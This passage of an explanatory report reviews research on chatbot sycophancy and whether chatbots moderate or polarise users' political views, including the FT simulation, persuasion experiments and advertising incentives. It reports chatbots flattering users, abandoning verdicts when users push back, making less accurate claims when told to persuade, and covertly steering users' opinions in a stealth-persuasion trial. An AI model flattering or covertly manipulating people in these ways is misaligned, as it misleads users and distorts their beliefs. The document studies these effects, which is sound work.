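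Following different state rules costs companies money. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the result as an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". A large company can pay lawyers to compare New York's ban with California's audits more easily than a start-up can. One national rule would be cheaper, but Congress hasn't passed one. In the meantime, if California's auditors measured sycophancy in the same chatbots that are covered by New York's ban on flattery, regulators could begin to see whether a ban changes what chatbots write.

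## Why did the Financial Times say chatbots pull users towards the centre?

The laws in New York and California treat a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users as a danger. In politics, some writers expect chatbots to have a healthier influence, drawing people away from fringe views and towards those of experts. The philosopher Dan Williams made this case in his essay of 3 March 2026, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. John Burn-Murdoch, a columnist and the chief data reporter at the Financial Times, then tested part of it with a simulation. His results are decent evidence that chatbots give more moderate answers than political hardliners would, but much weaker evidence that those answers change anyone's mind, because he assumed the size of the change.

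### Why Williams expects experts to regain influence

Newspapers and broadcasters used to decide which opinions reached a large audience, until social media let people bypass them. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes Williams as arguing that this helped populism by exposing voters to popular views that elites had marginalised, not by brainwashing them with "viral fake news".

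Williams thinks LLMs shift influence back towards experts, mainly because of what AI companies sell. Social media companies make money from attention, and outrage attracts a lot of it. AI companies hope to make money by offering everyone expert-level intelligence, and a chatbot that often made partisan or false claims would be a worse product. They could also damage their reputations, and perhaps be sued, if their chatbots give people dangerous misinformation.

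He also thinks chatbots are better than experts at explaining what experts believe. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he says this is because a chatbot can answer a person's exact question and any number of follow-ups, without the condescension people resent in human experts. He builds on the writer Dylan Matthews's idea that LLMs are an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning they bring people's views of reality closer together.

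Williams claims only that this will happen "at the margin". He expects that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the information people get. He also expects LLMs to be more reliable than the real-world alternatives "even if sycophancy and personalisation introduce genuine biases", as quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post that attacks the whole idea.

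The commercial argument works best where customers can check the answers. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) points out that AI companies build mainly for businesses, whose lawyers and bankers need accurate facts. A law firm will probably notice if a chatbot invents a court case, but it has much less reason to care whether the chatbot slants an answer about immigration.

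### What Burn-Murdoch's simulation found

Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. He had Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek discuss each topic several times with simulated users, which are LLMs told to play a person. According to Hvylya, half of the simulated users came with no information about their politics, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. He also used data from the polling company YouGov on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer, to give each chatbot a realistic mix of users.

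All four chatbots nudged hardliners towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch found that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but moderated committed conservatives. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided conversations towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly left and people on the far left towards the centre.

These results are more consistent with chatbots moderating extremists than with chatbots making everyone converge. If two people start exactly in the centre and one asks Grok while the other asks ChatGPT, their views should drift slightly apart.

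The result on conspiracy theories is clearer. Claims about rigged elections or vaccines causing autism are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population, but the chatbots "almost never express agreement" with these claims. This supports Williams's view of what chatbots tell people, at least on questions with a factual answer.

A Swedish study also found that most models' answers usually fall around the middle of the country's politics. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers gave six models 107 political issues and 77 writing tasks, such as drafting opinion pieces and social media posts. They classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral, then compared them with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Grok was the only model to deviate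 significantly from the middle, on migration, crime and gender.

Bastiaan Bruinsma, a senior lecturer at Chalmers, said most of the companies seem to aim for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts, but that Grok is different. Williams may be right about the commercial pressure on most companies, but an owner who wants a different slant can apparently get one. The researchers studied only the texts, so they can't tell whether reading them would change anyone's views.

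### How the averaging works

Burn-Murdoch needed a way to get from a chatbot's reply to a change in the user's views. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the column in UnHerd, describes what he did. He averaged the simulated user's starting view with the chatbot's reply, giving 80% of the weight to the user and 20% to the chatbot:

$$\text{new view} = 0.8 \times \text{starting view} + 0.2 \times \text{chatbot's reply}$$

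On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), a user at 9 who gets a reply at 6 would move to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, which is 0.6 points closer to the centre.

Any other weight would also have moved this user towards the centre. With 5% of the weight on the chatbot, the user would end up at 8.85, and with 50% at 7.5. Only a weight of zero would leave the user at 9. More generally, let $x$ be the user's starting view, $r$ the reply and $w$ the chatbot's weight, somewhere between 0 and 1. The user's new distance from the centre of the scale, 5, is then

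$$|(1-w)x + wr - 5| \;\le\; (1-w)\,|x-5| + w\,|r-5|$$

If the reply is closer to the centre than the user is, the right-hand side is smaller than $|x-5|$, the user's original distance from the centre. Under the formula, the user therefore becomes more moderate whenever the reply is less extreme, even if it falls on the other side of the centre. The weight determines how much the user moves.

The formula assumes that people respond to chatbots, so it can't be evidence that they do. Burn-Murdoch measured the position of the replies, and that result could have come out differently. If the chatbots had answered users at 9 with replies at 9.5, the formula would have predicted that those users became more extreme.

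However, hardliners are fairly easy to moderate in this simulation, because someone near the end of the scale has little room to move outwards. A chatbot that picked its position at random would average 5 and move users at 9 to 8.2 on average, which is further than a carefully reasoned reply at 6 would move them. From Arse to Elbow raises a similar suspicion, that chatbots just tend slightly towards a median position. The conspiracy results are some evidence against this, since a chatbot that answered at random would often agree that vaccines cause autism.

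### Is 20% a realistic weight?

Burn-Murdoch based the weight on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. It reports three experiments in which British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs. About 42,000 people took part, some more than once, which brought the participant total to 76,977. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to the LLM for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

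The LLMs moved people by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position. These figures rose to 15.9 and 26.1 with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

Rosen-Birch objects that these LLMs were told to persuade people, and that the study doesn't support a universal 20% shift towards whatever a chatbot favours. He is right on both points. An ordinary chatbot that explains both sides of a tax debate is doing something different from an LLM told to win the argument.

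But he also calls the weight arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Dividing a shift in points by the distance between the participant's starting position and the position the LLM argued for gives a weight. If a participant who disagrees starts at 25 and the LLM argues for complete agreement, at 100, the distance is 75 points, and a shift of 15.2 points gives a weight of about 20%. The starting point of 25 is invented, and Burn-Murdoch may have derived his figure in another way, but 20% looks like a reasonable estimate for a chatbot instructed to persuade someone who disagrees.

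Other results suggest lower weights. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a companion study in Nature in which chatbots argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections produced shifts of about 10 points.

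The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The table converts all these results into weights, using the same invented distance of 75 points. The one-month row assumes that the effect fades at the same rate among people who disagreed.

| Result | Shift, out of 100 | Implied weight | New view of a user at 9 after a reply at 6 |
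|---|---|---|---|
| Most persuasive combinations, people who disagreed (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 26.1 | 35% | 8.0 |
| Average conversation, people who disagreed (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 15.2 | 20% | 8.4 |
| Canadian and Polish elections (Bailey and Torres) | about 10 | 13% | 8.6 |
| Average conversation, one month later (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5.5 to 6.4 | 7% to 9% | 8.7 to 8.8 |
| Likely Trump voters, pro-Harris chatbot (Bailey and Torres) | 3.9 | 5% | 8.8 |

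The same user would therefore move between about 0.2 points and a full point. All these chatbots were instructed to argue for one side, so a chatbot without such instructions could have an even lower weight.

A society-wide estimate also depends on how many people discuss politics with chatbots. Participants in the experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how far people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that, in a survey of British adults just after the July 2024 election, only 9% had used chatbots for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 36% for social media. If 9% of the people at 9 on the scale moved to 8.4 after a conversation, the group's average would fall only to about 8.95.

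Chatbots are more popular now. Kotran cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which a quarter of American adults said they used chatbots daily and 42% said they used them to search for information. But people who use chatbots to look up drug interactions or recipes may not ask them about political topics such as abortion or taxes.

The persuasion study also complicates Williams's hope that persuasive chatbots will favour experts. The LLMs were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but they then tended to be less accurate. For example, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers chose a politically balanced set of positions, and the LLMs argued for whichever one they were given. A company could also use them to argue against experts.

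### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Rosen-Birch also objects to using one LLM to test how another would persuade a person. LLMs tend to be agreeable, and researchers don't know whether a change in what an LLM writes reflects anything like a change of belief. This is a good objection to many studies with simulated users, but it only partly applies to the method he describes. The formula determined the new view, so the simulated users only had to talk enough like real people to get the replies that real people would get.

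The simulated users may also have behaved differently from real ones. A simulated conservative with a persona from a survey probably states a clear opinion on the topic it has been given, while a real one might ask a loaded question, paste in a post from a favourite commentator or argue for an hour. Real people also choose their own topics, and hardliners might never ask a chatbot about the subjects on which they are most extreme. A stronger test would let people choose their own questions and measure their views before and after the conversation. Some experiments with human participants have come closer to this.

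### What counts as moderate?

The results depend on how Burn-Murdoch defined the centre. From Arse to Elbow noted that his charts put most Americans left of centre, with a large group at the far-left end. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, its author concluded that the questions were meant to bring out differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the "hardliners" were ordinary partisans who gave their party's answer to most questions. A chatbot that nudged them towards the centre would be making loyal Democrats slightly less loyal rather than talking people out of extremism.

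Burn-Murdoch also treats moderate views and expert views as though they coincide. On climate change they often don't, because the expert consensus that humans are warming the planet isn't halfway between the views of activists and sceptics. A chatbot that always took the middle position would mislead people about the science. On other questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, expertise can inform the debate but can't settle it.

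Another possibility is that chatbots favour existing policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% when the same trade-off was framed as something new. Since the trade-off was the same, expert knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. A preference for existing policies could look like moderation in a survey, because people at both ends of the scale tend to want large changes. In a country with extreme laws, however, the same preference would lead chatbots to defend those laws.

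### Does social media polarise people?

The column's headline contrasts chatbots with "populist and polarising" social media. Burn-Murdoch's main evidence is his own 2025 analysis, which showed that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. This doesn't show that reading those posts makes anyone more radical, since people with strong opinions may just be keener to share them.

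Polarisation between Democrats and Republicans began to grow in the 1970s, as From Arse to Elbow notes, so social media can't have started it. Older media may also have contributed. Burn-Murdoch (2025) himself posted about a study that attributes a third of the increase in American cultural conflict since 2000 to media fragmentation, particularly the rise of cable news. Social media could still have made polarisation worse.

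An Asia Times article argues that posting divisive material on social media is an easy way to gain followers and status, and that negative posts spread more readily than positive ones. It draws on a study of about 30 million Twitter posts from 182 American news sources. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, puts less weight on manipulation by algorithms and argues that social media mostly revealed popular views that already existed and made them seem more normal. If he is right, chatbots might reduce people's exposure to those views without removing the discontent behind them.

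The comparison is also uneven, because Burn-Murdoch measured social media by the opinions of people who post and chatbots by the content of their replies. A fairer test would compare what the same person reads in an hour of scrolling and in an hour of chatting. It would also measure whether chatbot use replaces social media use. Kotran applies the argument to people who use a chatbot instead of social media, but many people presumably use both.

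### Did the column account for sycophancy?

Rosen-Birch incorrectly accuses Burn-Murdoch of "completely ignoring" sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch writes that his result holds after accounting for "chatbots' sycophantic tendencies" and for differences in which chatbots partisans use. He found that chatbots directed hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs on average, even when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings.

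This tests whether chatbots mirror their users, because a chatbot can tailor its answer to a user's politics only if it has some information about them. If the chatbots had fully mirrored their users, a user at 9 would have received a reply at 9, and the formula would have produced no movement. The result is therefore evidence against complete mirroring.

A pull towards the centre is still compatible with a lot of partial mirroring. Suppose a chatbot replies at 6 when it knows nothing about the user, but at 8 when it knows the user is at 9. The user ends up at 8.8 instead of 8.4. The chatbot still moderates the user's view, but sycophancy has removed two thirds of the effect. To judge how much sycophancy matters, one would need to compare both the size and the direction of the movement with and without the persona.

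Telling a chatbot about someone's politics also puts less pressure on it than a real argument does. Huang and Cai found that models often reversed a moral verdict once the user disagreed with it, and Dana Calacci's research suggests that sycophancy worsens in longer conversations. A chatbot might therefore at first give a conservative user a balanced answer about immigration, then abandon it after the third complaint. A simulated user would reveal this only if it pushed back as persistently as an annoyed person might.

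Earlier research found more agreement with users' opinions. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave opinionated statements to five chatbots and recorded whether the replies agreed. All five tended to agree, some more than others. Those chatbots are now old, and the researchers measured agreement, not how extreme the replies were. If a user at 9 wants to abolish income tax and the chatbot agrees that taxes are too high but suggests a modest cut, the reply could count as agreement in their experiment and as moderation in Burn-Murdoch's.

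## Can chatbots flatter users and still moderate their politics?

Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots side with their users too readily, while Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots steer hardliners away from extreme views. These findings seem to conflict, because one would expect a chatbot that excuses someone for skipping a wedding to also agree with that person's views on immigration.

There are three main ways to reconcile the findings. Chatbots may defer to users on private conduct, where there is no agreed answer, but stick to their sources on public facts. They may flatter users personally while stating a mainstream position, for example by praising a "thoughtful question" about vaccines and then explaining that vaccines don't cause autism. Or one of the findings may not hold for real users, a particular worry for Burn-Murdoch's simulation, which had none. The evidence looks quite different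 for factual beliefs, political opinions and hostility towards the other party.

### Factual beliefs

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), researchers presented each side of a question to a model 20 times, in the style of a casual chat with a friend, and recorded how often it agreed.

| Topic | Agreed with the side it favoured | Agreed with the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
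| Classical music | 84% | 75% |
| Remote work | 100% | 10% |
| Vegetarianism | 85% | 0% |
| Climate change | 95% | 6% |
| Evolution | 100% | 0% |
| Shape of the Earth | 100% | 0% |

The model agreed with both cat lovers and dog lovers, but almost never with both sides of a scientific question. This roughly fits the idea that chatbots give way only where there is no agreed answer. But the model took a firm side on remote work and vegetarianism, which are matters of opinion, and it usually agreed with both sides of a question about sugar that has at least a rough factual answer. Apart from climate change, these topics have little to do with party politics.

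Chatbots can change what people believe about facts, too. In an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in Science in 2024, people told an LLM about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it gave them evidence tailored to their reasons. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that belief fell even among the most devout believers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine such trials, in which conspiracy beliefs fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. They also cite a trial in which the method worked even when participants thought the AI was a person.

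Brady and Finkel object that researchers designed these chatbots to challenge people with evidence. That is a good reason not to assume that ChatGPT has the same effect when someone casually says an election was stolen.

But there is also some evidence on ordinary chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute asked 1,147 British residents to research claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral with standard instructions, and others used a search engine. Both groups came to believe true claims more and false claims less, by almost exactly the same amount. So ordinary chatbots improved people's factual beliefs without being instructed to challenge anyone.

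The same team then tested sycophancy directly in a separate trial with 1,711 people. They gave GPT-4o either its standard instructions, instructions to argue for a randomly chosen view, or instructions to support whatever the user already believed. They found no difference in how much people learned. This surprising result counts against the view that flattery will leave people stuck in their misconceptions. However, the participants had been asked to research a topic, and someone who opens a chatbot hoping to win an argument may ask different questions.

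### Political opinions

The most direct test of political sycophancy found that it can make people more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version validated their views on gun control, another questioned them, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

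The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Overall, people who talked to the validating chatbots became more extreme and more certain, and people who talked to the challenging ones became less so. Participants also preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, while they saw the challenging ones as highly biased.

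These experiments included an unmodified chatbot and a control group for comparison, both of which the Stanford experiments lacked. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from the standard models. The danger seems to come from chatbots considerably more sycophantic than the ones people had at the time.

Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people, helps explain how a chatbot might flatter users and still moderate their politics. The researchers separated two things a sycophantic chatbot does: supplying facts that favour the user's side, and validating the user without any facts. The one-sided facts mostly explained why people's views became more extreme and certain, while validation mostly explained how much they enjoyed the conversation. If that is right, a chatbot that gave balanced facts could praise a user warmly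 and have little effect on their politics.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment supports the same conclusion, since a sycophantic chatbot still brought opposing users closer together. Users converged more when the chatbot voiced a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. The researchers found little sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept, so the information apparently produced the convergence. But most of the tasks were economic decisions, on which people have weaker loyalties than on abortion.

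A larger experiment on policy questions found no such convergence. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and used six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three quarters of the participants talked with a chatbot about one of 12 policy topics, and the rest talked with one about travel. The topics covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate and the behaviour of chatbots. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

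The researchers compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, questions experts and discusses the proposals in small groups. These polls had already covered the same 65 proposals, so the researchers could see whether a chatbot changes people's minds in the same way as deliberation.

When a deliberative poll had raised average support for a proposal, conversations with a chatbot tended to raise it too. In that respect, the results fit Williams's hope that chatbots will spread informed opinion.

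But the chatbots did not bring people's views closer together. On the questions about American politics, the standard deviation of views rose by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had fallen by 0.31 points in the polls but changed by only 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, which is well within the range of chance.

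Burn-Murdoch's formula predicts something else. If everyone moved a fifth of the way from their own view $x$ towards the same reply $r$, the standard deviation of their views would shrink by a fifth:

$$\text{SD}(0.8x + 0.2r) = 0.8\,\text{SD}(x)$$

If the chatbot instead mirrored every user exactly, the spread of users' views would stay the same. The spread could grow only if the replies varied more than those views did. So either the chatbots gave some rather extreme replies, or people don't simply average their views with what they read. The increase could also be partly chance, because the difference between people who discussed policy and those who discussed travel was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

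Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the missing convergence, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that deliberative polls work because people meet their opponents. A Republican who hears a neighbour describe a medical bill may learn something missing from a balanced summary of healthcare policy.

Opposing users more forcefully isn't a reliable solution either. Wise and colleagues had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4 Turbo. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally. The framed chatbots moved average preferences in the intended directions, but a third of conservatives resisted the one that favoured cuts and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. People in both groups hardened their original positions. The study was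 small and exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish it or did not qualify, so the exact shares are unreliable.

### Hostility towards the other side

People can disagree about taxes without disliking each other. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Chatbots seem better at reducing this gap than at changing opinions, at least for a while.

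*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who is agreeing with the user. In the study, 1,983 American partisans wrote down their position on an issue they cared about and then discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot posed as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a "Republican" who also opposed them.

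The researchers compared the other chatbots with one that shared both the participant's party and their opinion, since that is the political conversation people most often have. The chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced the gap in warmth the most, by 5.3 points from an average of 47.5 before the conversation, mostly by making people feel warmer towards the other party. The chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mostly by making people feel cooler towards their own side.

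This result suggests that agreement doesn't always polarise people. The most effective chatbot told people they were right, and it reduced hostility because the praise came from an apparent opponent. Ordinary chatbots don't introduce themselves as Republicans, so they can't normally have this effect.

None of the chatbots detectably changed participants' own positions. When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. The one exception was that people who had met a member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view.

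In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) varied which side participants had to argue. Of their 527 American participants, 469 debated or discussed an issue with a chatbot and the other 58 wrote an essay. Some defended their own view against a chatbot that opposed it. Others played devil's advocate, so the chatbot defended their real view.

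Based on classroom research, Zhu and colleagues expected playing devil's advocate to work better than arguing one's own side. Instead, people who argued their own side against a disagreeing chatbot showed a larger immediate fall in hostility (d = 0.21) and moved further towards the other side on the issue (d = 0.20). Both effects were small, but these participants also became less supportive of democratic norms than people who wrote an essay for their own side.

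In both experiments, a chatbot could reduce hostility by disagreeing, or by agreeing while speaking for the other party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) did not test a chatbot that disagreed. In that study, 500 partisans spent ten minutes learning what a chatbot representing the other party thought about environmental policy, and rated their warmth towards that party before and after. Everyone talked to the same kind of chatbot, so some of the improvement may have come from rating the party twice.

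Evidence from a real forum suggests that opinions and hostility can even move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), first released in January, analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release. The study scored each comment's political slant by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress.

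After the release, liberal users posted more liberal comments and conservative users posted more conservative ones. The average shift would put a typical author among the most extreme 30% on their side. Comments also became less toxic, enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile for toxicity.

The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Comments that were probably written with an LLM's help tended to echo the post they were answering. This reinforced the shared view in replies to political allies and softened the disagreement in replies to opponents. The reinforcing effect was much stronger, so the forum became more divided overall.

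This sycophancy is slightly unusual because the model sides with the post it is given, not necessarily with the person using it. The explanation also accounts for the division better than it accounts for the civility. Toxicity fell even in comments that people had apparently written themselves, so polite AI prose can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forum's norms changed. They also ran checks to rule out the 2022 midterm elections as a cause, but comparing one forum before and after a date can't exclude every other explanation.

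### How often do people talk politics with a chatbot?

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss politics with chatbots, which few of them may do otherwise. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million real conversations from three public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them. Even that figure defines political content broadly, including requests for help with immigration forms and complaints to public agencies. People asked for information, drafts and summaries far more often than they stated an opinion.

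This limits how much political flattery there can be. A chatbot can't agree with an opinion the user hasn't expressed, and a request to summarise a court ruling reveals little about the user's views. But major events can draw out more opinions. After the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Donald Trump, political conversations in the United States became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while comparable conversations elsewhere did not. The datasets cover people who agreed to share their chats or used a public test site, so the 3.9% figure isn't an estimate for all users.

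Velez and colleagues measured how ordinary use of a chatbot affects opinions. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the normal version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

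The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

On the experiment's five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points and the quiet persuasion by 0.05. If someone starts at 2 and the chatbot argues for 5, which is 3 points away, Burn-Murdoch's formula implies a weight of 16% for the open conversation and about 2% for the quiet persuasion.

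| Type of persuasion | Shift on the five-point scale | Implied weight | New view of a user at 9 after a reply at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.49 | 16% | 8.5 |
| Eight weeks of occasional remarks | 0.05 | about 2% | 8.95 |

Burn-Murdoch's 20% is therefore fairly close for a conversation that sets out to persuade, but about ten times too high for ordinary use. This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the people it had instructions to persuade, and 40% of those people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to bring it up. A passing remark during a conversation about household bills also isn't very persuasive. Even among people who heard the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard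 deviations.

Basic income was meant to be an easy case, because few Americans have firm views on it. Only 0.3% of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion, so a chatbot has few chances to moderate or flatter users on those subjects.

### Could memory make chatbots more partisan?

Users don't have to state their political views in every conversation if the chatbot remembers them from an earlier one. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes research at MIT and Penn State on "perspective sycophancy", in which a chatbot reflects a user's values or political beliefs back at them. With memory on, the chatbots were more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear and could tailor a news update to their politics.

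In the 2025 paper *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, participants compared two political explanations and rated how closely each matched their own views. This is a sensible way to detect mirroring, since people know their own politics better than a judge model does. But the study had only 38 participants, and a reply that matches someone's views isn't necessarily slanted, because their views may be correct. CJR notes that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the presentation of news.

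Users may not know what a chatbot has remembered. Another study that CJR describes examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories belonging to 80 people and found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has presented political customisation as a feature, saying in August 2025 that ChatGPT should start from a "fairly center-of-the-road" position but become "super woke" or conservative if a user wants that.

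There is little sign so far that chatbots infer a user's other political views from one opinion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports on conversations in which users presented themselves as pro-life or pro-choice, asked about abortion, and then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns tracked the user's position on abortion. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.1 for strongly pro-life users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. Grok leaned towards gun rights for strongly pro-life users but didn't lean as far towards gun control for strongly pro-choice users.

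Burn-Murdoch found moderation even when the chatbots were given a user's political leanings, but a short description in a simulation is a weak substitute for two years of conversations. Memory could matter most for people who use one chatbot for everything, because their earlier conversations would reveal their politics before they asked a political question.

### Will advertising reward political flattery?

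Brady and Finkel, who study polarisation at Northwestern University, expect advertising to make chatbots more sycophantic. They compare chatbots with social media. Facebook introduced its first engagement-based algorithm in 2009, and Twitter and YouTube took similar paths. The companies wanted people to stay longer because that brought in advertising revenue. They weren't trying to polarise anyone, but divisive posts held people's attention, so the algorithms spread them. Users who got likes for expressing outrage then learned to express more of it.

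On Brady and Finkel's account, a chatbot company that depends on advertising has a similar incentive. People seldom come back to a product because it challenges them, so a chatbot that maximises attention will validate their political grievances, even if nobody at the company decides to make it polarising. The conspiracy experiments give little reason to expect otherwise, because the chatbots in them challenged users' beliefs rather than validating them.

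OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. Brady and Finkel reported in June that OpenAI had begun showing ads to free ChatGPT users in February and that, within six weeks, annualised ad revenue had passed $100 million, from more than 600 advertisers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion by the end of August, from tens of thousands of advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. These figures project recent revenue over a full year, so the last one may partly reflect Christmas shopping.

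OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Brady and Finkel reply that this misses the point, because they think the need for attention will gradually affect how OpenAI designs the whole product. They are less worried that a shoe company will pay for a favourable answer. They also note that Facebook offered similar reassurance about its news feed.

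OpenAI's January principles include another promise that addresses this worry more directly: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Reece, a blogger, doubts that a company earning money from ads can resist the temptation for long. OpenAI also says that ads can't appear near political topics. Complaining about the government therefore brings in no advertising revenue directly, but a user who enjoys it may return to ask about topics where ads can appear, such as holidays.

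An obvious objection is that a chatbot, unlike a social network, has no likes, no audience and no strangers' posts to get angry about. Brady and Finkel answer that the business model matters more than the technology, and that broadcast television also had to capture attention for advertisers. But television is an awkward example, because the big American networks relied on advertising for decades while trying not to offend viewers of either party. Advertising can reward blandness when a company wants everyone as a customer, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

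The objection is also stronger for hostility toward political opponents than for opinions on policy. On social media, people learn to dislike the other side partly by seeing its worst members every day. A chatbot can agree with someone's views on tax without showing them posts that infuriate them.

Brady and Finkel's argument depends on whether political agreement keeps customers, and the evidence is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred validating chatbots. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot quietly argued against them were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, though they used it just as much during the study. But Conlon and Schwardmann found less demand for their extra-sycophantic chatbot than for the ordinary one. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards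 more sycophancy over time. That is reassuring about the past, but it may not predict what companies will do now that ChatGPT has advertising, which is less than a year old.

### Which explanation fits best?

For factual beliefs, the best explanation is that chatbots are much less likely to give in to users when there is a well-established answer. They can excuse a user's behaviour towards a sister and still refuse to say that the Earth is flat. Their training data contains plenty of evidence about the Earth's shape, but they have only the user's account of the family quarrel.

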